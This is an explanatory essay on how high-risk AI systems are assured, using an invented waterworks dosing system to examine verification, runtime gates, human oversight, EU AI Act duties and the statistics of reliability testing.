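# Assurance of high-risk AI systems: what governance frameworks should require of verification, runtime control and human oversight

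## What does it mean to assure a high-risk AI system?

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property in a stated use, where the confidence rests on evidence that other people can examine. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have worked at it for decades, because nobody wants to learn from accidents whether a design was safe. Governments now want it for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI systems whose failure could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. (EU law gives the term a narrower meaning, a list of classes that includes critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues explain in *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025).)

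*Systems and software engineering* (2025), the ISO/IEC/IEEE international vocabulary standard for the field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Such a claim specifies a property, the limits within which its value should lie, the remaining uncertainty, and the period and conditions for which it holds. Suppose a waterworks lets an AI system propose how much of each treatment chemical to add. One claim could be that fewer than a stated number of hazardous doses a year will reach the mains until the next software version, while the river water stays within a stated range of temperature and cloudiness. Evidence could show this to be false, whereas "the dosing system is safe" is too vague to count as a claim.

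The conditions stated in such a claim make up the operating domain, within which the system should work and its evidence holds. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, includes the same limit in its definition of assurance with the phrase "while operating within its defined scope". If the river floods and the water leaves the stated range, the old evidence no longer supports the claim, even if the doses happen to stay correct.

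### Safety, compliance and trust

Safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, and assurance concerns what people have good grounds to believe about that property. A dosing system might run for twenty years without harming anyone even though nobody ever had good reason to expect that. An auditor can also reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, makes this point by defining its assurance levels in terms of the auditor's confidence. A rule that requires "high assurance" therefore requires very little unless it also names the claim to be assured.

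Assurance also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC/IEEE tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society". Evidence might show that a hazardous dose will reach a town's water mains about once in a century, but the people who drink the water and the officials who answer to them should decide whether to accept that risk.

Compliance means having done what a rule requires, and it is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for ordinary software. The UK nuclear sector justifies a computer-based system by showing excellence in production, which mostly means compliance with accepted standards and good practice, and by independently assessing whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for the country's nuclear regulator, explains why the first justification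 is weaker for AI. Good practice in conventional software works because each stage of development finds and removes faults from earlier stages. Model training has no comparable way to find and remove faults, so a developer can follow every step and still not know how the model will behave. Legal wording also weakens the link between compliance and safety, because terms such as "appropriate accuracy" and "sufficient robustness", as Buscemi and colleagues note, need interpreting for each use.

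Trust is a state of mind, and people can trust a system for bad reasons. Adelard separates a user's general readiness to trust AI, which varies with age, experience and temperament, from how trustworthy a particular system seems to that user. Neither necessarily reflects the evidence about the system. Operators who have watched a system succeed for months may stop checking it, and may keep trusting it after the incoming data have drifted from its training data. Others second-guess a sound system and lose its benefits.

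Not everyone uses "assurance" in the standard's sense. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) applies it broadly to ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, and counts more than 524 companies offering these services in the British market. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on accounting to distinguish audits, which look mainly at outcomes after deployment, from assurance, which also examines the process that produced those outcomes and continues through the system's life. They also want assurance to be constructive and potentially voluntary. Their attention to process is useful because process and outcomes each give an incomplete signal. These last two qualities seem optional, since a regulator deciding whether to refuse a licence needs justified confidence as much as a developer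 looking for improvements does.

### Four safeguards at a waterworks

Verification checks, by test or proof, that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the specification and the system suit the actual use. A system can pass verification and fail validation. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an example that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding catalyst. It was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "variables" to mean software values, such as the catalyst valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, the computer left the setting unchanged and the reactor overheated. Testing the code against the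 programmers' interpretation would have found no error.

Verification produces test results or proofs about whether a system meets its specification. Validation produces evidence about whether that specification was the right one, drawn from realistic trials and from people who know the work. Engineers do most verification and validation before deployment.

Runtime control operates while the system is running. Automatic checks block, change or stop actions, and a fallback (a simpler action or controller) takes over when the checks reject what the AI proposes. The evidence for runtime control is a test or proof of the checking mechanism and logs of the actions it allowed and stopped.

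Human oversight is monitoring and intervention by people who have the power, information and time to change the outcome. It produces records, from trials and daily work, of what people noticed and whether they acted in time. Overseers can easily lose the information they need. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. Control had improved less than the company expected, because experienced operators used to catch problems while walking through the plant, by noticing a new smell or a change of sound, and they could not smell or hear these things from the control room.

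The figures in this example are invented. The waterworks' AI system makes 1,000 chemical dosing proposals a day, of which 10 are hazardous. An automatic gate checks the proposals and wrongly admits 5% of the hazardous ones. A human operator catches 60% of the hazardous proposals shown to them. Few real plants would accept ten hazardous proposals a day.

All four safeguards apply to this plant. Verification would test whether the gate enforces the dose limits in its specification. Validation would test whether those limits keep the water fit to drink, both in a dry August and after a storm. The gate is the runtime control, and it needs a fallback for when it rejects a proposed dose. The obvious fallback is to keep the last dose, but that could repeat the reactor's mistake if the river has changed since. The operator provides human oversight if the screen shows enough information to judge a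 dose and the pump waits for the operator's answer.

### Chance and malice

Operational uncertainty is not knowing how a system will behave when conditions, users or data differ from those in its tests, without anyone trying to make it fail. At a waterworks, for example, snowmelt may cloud the river, or dirt may slowly build up on a sensor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives several ordinary causes. A model with no training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in freezing weather. Even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data that the model receives. Such shifts are often gradual, and detecting them is itself a major problem.

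Adversarial uncertainty is uncertainty about which failures an attacker will find and exploit. An attacker can search for the input the model handles worst and use it repeatedly, whereas natural inputs such as snowmelt vary without regard to the model's weaknesses. A failure that chance would produce once in a million proposals may stay that rare for years under natural conditions, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can cause it at will.

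In computer security, this is the contrast between Murphy's computer and Satan's computer. Engineers who build reliable software work on Murphy's computer, which suffers random faults. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes the harder job of programming a machine that is under the control of an intelligent opponent and gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) adds that this happens "again and again".

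Anderson and Needham had good evidence that the job is harder. They studied cryptographic protocols, which are about as small as programs get, with perhaps two to five messages by which computers identify each other. One protocol, published in 1982, let the receiver of a message impersonate its sender, and nobody noticed until 1994. In another case, customers bought tokens for prepayment electricity meters, and the designers of one system had protected the value stored on the token but not the tariff code. People could therefore make tokens that set the tariff to a fraction of a cent per unit and kept a meter running almost forever, a change that ordinary wear would be very unlikely to produce.

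Attackers also tend to take the easiest route. At the waterworks, someone with the password to the pump controller can control the pumps without fooling the model. In the banking and metering systems that Anderson and Needham discuss, most security failures came from design and management mistakes rather than broken encryption. Nearly thirty years later, the National Academies warned that attacks on the ordinary software and networks around an AI component may be a larger risk than novel attacks on the component itself.

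For this reason, a claim about attack needs a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can reach and what resources they have. The threat model defines the conditions under which the claim holds, as the operating domain does for a claim about ordinary conditions. The two kinds of claim are harder to keep distinct in some languages. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes first separating the two, because they rest on different risk models, methods of analysis and types of evidence, and then studying how they interact. For example, a security threat can defeat the safety claim for an automated vehicle even if its engineers have an answer to every hazardous scenario they identified.

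### Why learned systems are harder to assure

Conventional software assurance assumes that someone has specified what the system should do for every input, that engineers have turned this specification into a design, and that others can inspect the design and trace a failure to its source. These assumptions don't hold for learned systems, and Adelard attributes most of the difficulty to the fact that their behaviour comes largely from data.

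Nobody has a complete specification for recognising a person in a photograph. Anyone who could state the correct output for every possible image could probably build the recogniser without AI. The written requirement is therefore as general as "identify humans in an image", and the training data in effect becomes the detailed specification. The model learns from the data even where the data conflict with the written requirement.

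Testing is also less informative for learned models, because a small change in the input can change the output substantially. If a conventional dosing controller works properly at 10 degrees and at 12, an engineer who has read the code can usually infer something about its behaviour at 11. A learned model's output is often too irregular for that inference. Tests can still estimate its average failure rate, but a passed test gives little assurance about neighbouring inputs. The National Academies report that sensor noise invisible to the human eye can cause an image classifier to make errors, and cite a well-known demonstration in which added noise caused a system to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs. A few such inputs will occur by chance, and an attacker can search for them deliberately.

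A repair to conventional software usually affects only a small part of the program, so testers can concentrate on that part. Retraining a model to remove one error alters its behaviour across all inputs and may well introduce errors elsewhere, so Adelard concludes that all the tests must be repeated after every change. If a system continues to learn in service, the developer would have to show that every possible future change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

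The contrast with conventional software is easy to exaggerate. Shaw argues that specifications for conventional software are also incomplete and out of date, and that engineers mostly work until the result is good enough for the task. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated damages above $5 billion. Its first explanation, in Shaw's summary, was that it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night. Data can therefore miss the checks applied to code even when no learned model is involved. Shaw still sees a difference in kind, because the results of generative AI are statistical predictions, which support only probabilistic assertions about their correctness.

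How much this rules out depends on what needs assuring. Adelard judges that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, and that the problems of specifying and testing one are effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications. The same study does not rule out AI at nuclear sites. British licensees have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and an AI system that removes more risk than it adds, perhaps a robot that enters places too dangerous for people, might pass that test.

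Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and tell engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". They would treat the model as an untrusted black box, guard it from outside, and seek assurance for the deployed system as a whole. This advice suits the waterworks well, to the extent that a few chemical limits can define a hazardous dose and simple software can enforce them. It suits a general-purpose assistant less well, as they acknowledge, because correct behaviour is hard to specify and the checker will probably have to be AI too. An AI checker would have its own incomplete specification and irregular outputs.

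## What do current rules require?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes the law as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. For high-risk systems, the Act works as an assurance regime because companies have to produce evidence about a system both before they sell it and while customers use it. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer. For the dosing system, the supplier is the provider and the waterworks is the deployer.

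An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

Whether the dosing system is on the list depends on the definition of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that definition in July 2026. AI that serves only to optimise performance or add convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by marketing the dosing system as a way to save chemicals, since a wrong dose can make people ill. A supplier with a good automatic gate might still argue that a model failure endangers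 nobody. The new text does not settle whether regulators should judge the model with or without its gate.

### Evidence before the sale

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, update the analysis with data from the field, and take measures to reduce the risks. It must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Defining them beforehand is valuable because a provider who sees the results first can pick a threshold that the system happens to meet.

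However, the provider chooses the threshold, and the article sets no minimum number of tests and no level of statistical confidence. The dosing system makes 1,000 proposals a day, of which 990 are harmless and ten are hazardous. Its provider could set a threshold of 98% harmless proposals in advance, pass the test honestly, and sell the system.

The risk that remains after these steps must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges or on what scale, so the provider will usually judge first. Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, this excludes risks that nobody can do much about, which are often the best reason not to deploy a system.

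Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. Training data in effect become the detailed specification of a learned model, so this is close to a duty to write that specification well. A provider that trained its model on data from slow lowland rivers and sold it to an Alpine town would be in breach if it ignored the difference. But the article sets no threshold for "sufficiently representative", and it covers only the data used in development. The deployer is responsible for the data that the system receives later only to the extent that it controls them, which for a waterworks excludes the condition of the river.

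Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and an annex lists what it must contain. A provider can supply every item without explaining which test supports which claim, so the assessor then has to reconstruct the argument. Since July 2026, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may fill in a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

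Article 13, on instructions for use, is the closest the Act comes to requiring an operating domain. The provider must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested for and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A stated range of water temperature and cloudiness would meet this duty very well, but a general warning about extreme weather would probably meet it too, even though it would give operators almost no information.

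To support these duties, Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions for matters such as design, design verification and the handling of modifications. The 2026 amendments let smaller firms scale this system to their size, provided they keep the same degree of rigour. An inspector who finds Article 17 fully satisfied learns about the organisation but little about the doses, because good process is a weak guide to how a trained model behaves.

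### People, logs and the missing gate

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The list is a good description of what an overseer needs, but an overseer can have every ability on it and still miss most errors. It includes no measure of success, and the provider does not have to run a trial to count how many hazardous proposals operators catch.

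For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article specifically requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can do great harm.

Article 14 also mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Some systems have an obvious safe state, but a waterworks that stops dosing may send untreated water to the town. Its stop button therefore needs a fallback, which the provider has to work out.

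Article 26 obliges the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention time. An operator who checks 1,000 proposals spread evenly over 24 hours has about 86 seconds for each. A regulator might interpret "necessary support" as including enough time, but an understaffed waterworks might not. The 2026 amendments kept the requirement that overseers be competent but relaxed a more general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

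Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. A waterworks that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the records of one spring's snowmelt before the next.

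Providers largely decide what goes into those logs. Article 12 requires automatic recording of events that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Most current logs hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. This seems right for the waterworks. If a bad dose reaches the mains, a log of the proposal and the approval does not show whether the operator studied the screen, clicked through out of habit, or believed that a colleague was checking.

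The largest omission is in runtime control, where no article requires an automatic gate between the model and the pumps. Article 9 calls for control measures "where appropriate" against risks that design can't remove, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which a provider may use. A provider who judges the model good enough could therefore comply without a gate. This is a weak rule for a system whose dangerous outputs simple software can recognise, because a gate is inexpensive to build and easier to test than the model.

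### Article 15 on faults and attacks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares this legal language with the terms machine-learning researchers use and finds that the article contains two different duties.

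Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside them or in their surroundings, especially where they interact with people or other systems. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This separation of unintended problems from deliberate attacks closely matches the distinction between operational and adversarial uncertainty.

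The Act's remedies for faults and attacks also differ. For faults, it suggests redundancy, and for systems that keep learning in use, it requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. For attacks, it calls for measures, where appropriate, to deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), breaches of confidentiality and flaws in the model. Redundancy such as a second cloudiness sensor helps if mud blocks the first, but does little against an intruder who can write to both.

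A provider will often not know which paragraph of Article 15 an event falls under. Suppose the sensor reports clear water during a flood and the model proposes too low a chemical dose. This is a paragraph 4 failure if mud caused the false reading and a paragraph 5 failure if someone altered it. The same defence may work in both cases, for example a gate that compares the reading with one from an independent instrument on another network. But each case needs different evidence. Ten years of maintenance records can show how often mud blocks a sensor but not how often someone will tamper with one. The provider therefore needs one claim with an operating domain and another with a threat model, even if a single device supports both. Article 15 does not expressly require either.

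The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves out some attackers. An operator with a valid password who enters false readings is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. Article 9 may cover the case as foreseeable misuse, but it doesn't list attacks as Article 15 does, so a provider could miss this one.

The article leaves several key terms undefined. Nolte, Rateike and Finck use paragraph 4 to interpret "appropriate" robustness to mean that a system must be as resilient as possible. This reading is legally plausible, but it gives engineers no stopping point, because they could always add another sensor. Article 8 limits this somewhat, since compliance takes account of a system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider can then defend itself by showing that no competitor does more, even though the competitors' systems could all be fragile too.

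"Consistently" is also open to several readings. One is that average performance stays the same from year to year. The dosing system could meet that standard by being right 99% of the time each year, even if it were right only 90% of the time in the weeks after storms, when the town would face ten times the usual risk. A stricter reading would require the provider to keep performance above some floor in every condition it claims to cover. The text of the article allows both readings, but only the stricter one protects people after a storm.

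The Act does not define "lifecycle". A system's lifecycle might begin with the first design decision or with the first sale, and it might end when the provider stops issuing updates or when the last customer switches the system off. Article 12 uses a different word, "lifetime", for the period over which a system must be able to keep logs, and the Act does not define that either. The ambiguity matters at a waterworks, where equipment often stays in use long after its supplier has stopped supporting it.

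The Act leaves others to decide how accuracy and robustness are measured. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for both, but does not mention cybersecurity. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Providers choose the metric, so figures from two of them may not be comparable. For example, one provider of a dosing system might count harmless doses, while another might count doses within 5% of what a chemist would have chosen.

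The 2026 amendments add a second way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting them, but the recitals limit this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. This limit is important because a product can handle ordinary security matters such as passwords and updates well while its model remains easy to fool. An inspector should therefore check that the declaration addresses poisoned data and adversarial examples.

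### New dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The amendments did not change the text of Articles 9, 12 to 15 and 26. Apart from reducing paperwork, they mainly change where the duties apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify cases in which product law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

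Older systems get a large exemption. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A supplier that first sold a dosing system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private water companies for years without any Article 15 evidence. The exemption may also discourage suppliers from fixing weaknesses they discover, because a significant redesign would make them subject to all the high-risk duties at once. It is unclear whether retraining, the most likely change to a learned system, counts as a significant design change.

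The legislature gave the lack of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. In EU product law, a harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into technical specifications. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the law, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

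By October 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published one of these standards, EN 18286, on quality management. The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only if it is also cited in the Official Journal. The Commission ordered a new text because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management, has different goals and definitions from Article 17.

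EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, gives providers a clearer way to organise governance, documentation and control over a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything", because it concerns the provider's organisation and, of all the standards, bears least directly on how a system behaves. A provider can follow it in full and still have no agreed method for measuring robustness to a flood or an intruder.

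The standards that might define "appropriate" were still in development in October 2026. A year earlier, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The dates when legal duties begin no longer depend on the standards being ready, and in early December 2026 providers of Annex III systems had just under a year left before theirs began.

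### Aviation, South Korea and the United States

Civil aviation is an example of narrower regulation. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU's aviation rules must take its high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 regulation extended that instruction to more parts of aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by proposing detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07).

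EASA's proposal limits how critical an AI function may be and excludes systems that continue to learn in service. Both limits match the available evidence better than Article 15 of the AI Act does. The Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning as long as the provider deals with feedback loops, although Adelard doubts that developers can usually assure such a system. EASA's exclusion avoids that problem. If nobody can yet show that a learned component is reliable enough for a function whose failure would bring down an aircraft, the limit on criticality keeps the component out of that function, whereas Article 15 would allow the use and require as much resilience as possible.

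Such a cap also excludes AI that might have made the most critical functions safer. It depends on grading functions by what happens when they fail, which aircraft engineers have long done. A waterworks could draw up a similar scale fairly easily, from a slightly wasteful chemical dose to a poisonous one. But there is no agreed scale for hiring software or exam scoring, where the harm is an unfair decision that the victim may never discover.

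South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU law in outline. Operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care, lending and drinking water must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep documents that show they have done so. The Act leaves much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, so it shares the EU law's problem of setting general duties first and leaving the means of checking them for later.

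The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary and sets no tolerable level of risk. It groups the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Its recommendation that organisations document the risks and properties they will not or cannot measure would improve the EU Act. A provider that stated beside its accuracy figure that nobody had tested the system against tampered sensors would help the waterworks more than one that promised appropriate cybersecurity. However, a voluntary framework gives providers little reason to disclose such a gap, since doing so might lose them the sale.

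### Too heavy or too vague?

Some critics consider the EU's duties excessive, and the legislature partly agreed. The recitals of the 2026 regulation describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected", based on experience so far and stakeholder consultations, but give no measured cost. Other critics, including Buscemi and colleagues, find the duties too vague to verify, and the undefined words in Article 15 support that criticism.

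These two complaints are more compatible than they sound, because the recitals attribute the heavy burden largely to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. A provider that takes "as resilient as possible" seriously cannot tell when it has done enough, and may spend heavily on tests and legal advice to cover every reading of the phrase. A careless provider can write in the file, at almost no cost, that its robustness is appropriate, and an inspector would struggle to prove it wrong.

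Part of the burden would remain even if every term were clear. A firm of twenty people has to set up a quality system, assemble a technical file and run a monitoring process, however simple its product is. The simplified forms are a reasonable way to reduce that work. Postponing the dates helps less, because it doesn't permanently lower compliance costs or define any terms. Its value depends on what the standards contain when they are published.

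Loose wording is defensible because the same law covers exam scoring, credit decisions and water treatment, and no single error rate could suit them all. A figure that legislators chose in 2024 might well be outdated by 2028. Standards can be specific to a technical problem, and committees can revise them more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

The problem with this defence is that some of the missing numbers, such as how many hazardous doses a year a town should tolerate, are not technical. The committee that drafts the AI standards consists of experts from industry, society and academia. Commission officials observe its meetings and review the results. If the committee set the tolerable rate, it would be making a public decision with little public involvement. It could instead prescribe how providers must measure and report the rate, including the conditions and attackers they must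 test against, and let the authorities responsible for drinking water set the acceptable figure.

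## How much testing does a claim about failure rates need?

The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against probabilistic thresholds, but it does not specify how many tests they must run. Statistics gives the minimum number of tests needed to support any claimed failure rate. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nobody is trying to make the system fail, since an attacker can repeat any input that causes a failure.

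### The rule of three

Suppose each dosing proposal has the same probability p of putting a hazardous dose into the mains, independently of the others. The probability that n proposals are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

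The waterworks' AI system makes 1,000 proposals a day, which gives these figures:

| Claimed limit on hazardous doses | Average gap between them at that rate | Clean proposals needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 years | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 27 years | 30 million | 82 years |

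Whatever the claimed failure rate, the test needs to last about three times the average gap between failures at that rate. A month's trial can therefore show only that the town gets a hazardous dose no more than once every ten days on average, a rate few towns would accept.

A confidence level of 95% means that a system failing at exactly the limit would pass the test 5% of the time, not that the plant is 95% likely to be safe. If the supplier of a system at that limit could run the month's trial fourteen times and report only a clean run, the system would have about an even chance of passing, so an assessor needs to know about every run.

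Real trials also produce failures. In the invented waterworks example, the model makes ten hazardous proposals a day. The gate lets through an average of 0.5 a day, and 0.2 a day reach the mains if the operator catches 60% of the rest. That is one in 5,000 proposals, so a month's trial would produce about six hazardous doses. Six failures could not support a claim of one in 10,000, but they would not quite refute it either, because a system failing at exactly that rate would produce six or more about 8% of the time. With even a single failure, the supplier would need about 47,000 proposals to support the claim, instead of the 30,000 needed with none.

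### Why very low rates are out of reach

The most critical systems would take impractically long to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such software would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

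*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much testing driverless cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

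In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, which updates what an observer believed before the test (the prior) with the test results. If the observer begins in complete ignorance, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again. Such an observer must therefore see the system run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

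Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, especially if it means retraining a learned model, so a tester cannot simply add the clean trials before a repair to those after it.

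Standards writers have known for years that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 states this difficulty, though it highly recommends such testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level.

None of this sets a universal limit on what testing can show, which depends on the system, the budget and what other evidence exists. Other writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting such a limit, for example one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they rejected that reading and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd.

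### Getting by with fewer live trials

Simulation can save time. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly, if they can test it much faster than real time. The dosing system makes only one proposal every 86 seconds. At that rate, 30 million tests would take 82 years, but a computer that ran ten a second would finish them in about five weeks.

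However, the computer needs 30 million realistic river conditions. Ten years of logs from the plant would hold fewer than four million, and replaying a logged condition adds no information if the model always gives the same answer to it. A simulator has to generate the rest, and its designers may leave out conditions nobody thought of. The test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether each dose was hazardous, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Because the operator can't review ten proposals a second, a fast simulation can only bound how often hazardous doses get past the gate, not how many reach the mains.

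By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If the oracle is wrong about one condition, it will be wrong every time that condition occurs, so more runs will not reveal the mistake.

Engineers can also save trials by using prior evidence that the software is reliable, such as its simple design or the supplier's record. But if they start out confident, their conclusion may depend mostly on that confidence and very little on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

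Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger by using only the beliefs that an expert can defend and assuming the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with a claim and the expert's confidence in it. Small doubts matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 and has no defensible opinion about the other 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next proposal could be slightly more than one in 100.

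Clean trials then help, because they quickly rule out systems that fail very often. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the dosing software has no fault that could cause a hazardous dose. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance of a failure rate just above the claimed limit b, which is the hardest to rule out with clean trials. The prior odds in favour of faultless software are 9 to 1, and n clean trials multiply them by about e^(nb). To reach 95% confidence, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, so nb needs to be only about 0.75 instead of 3. They can support a limit of one in 10,000 after a week instead of a month, and one in 10 million after about 20 years instead of 82. If they started at 50% confidence, they would save almost no testing time.

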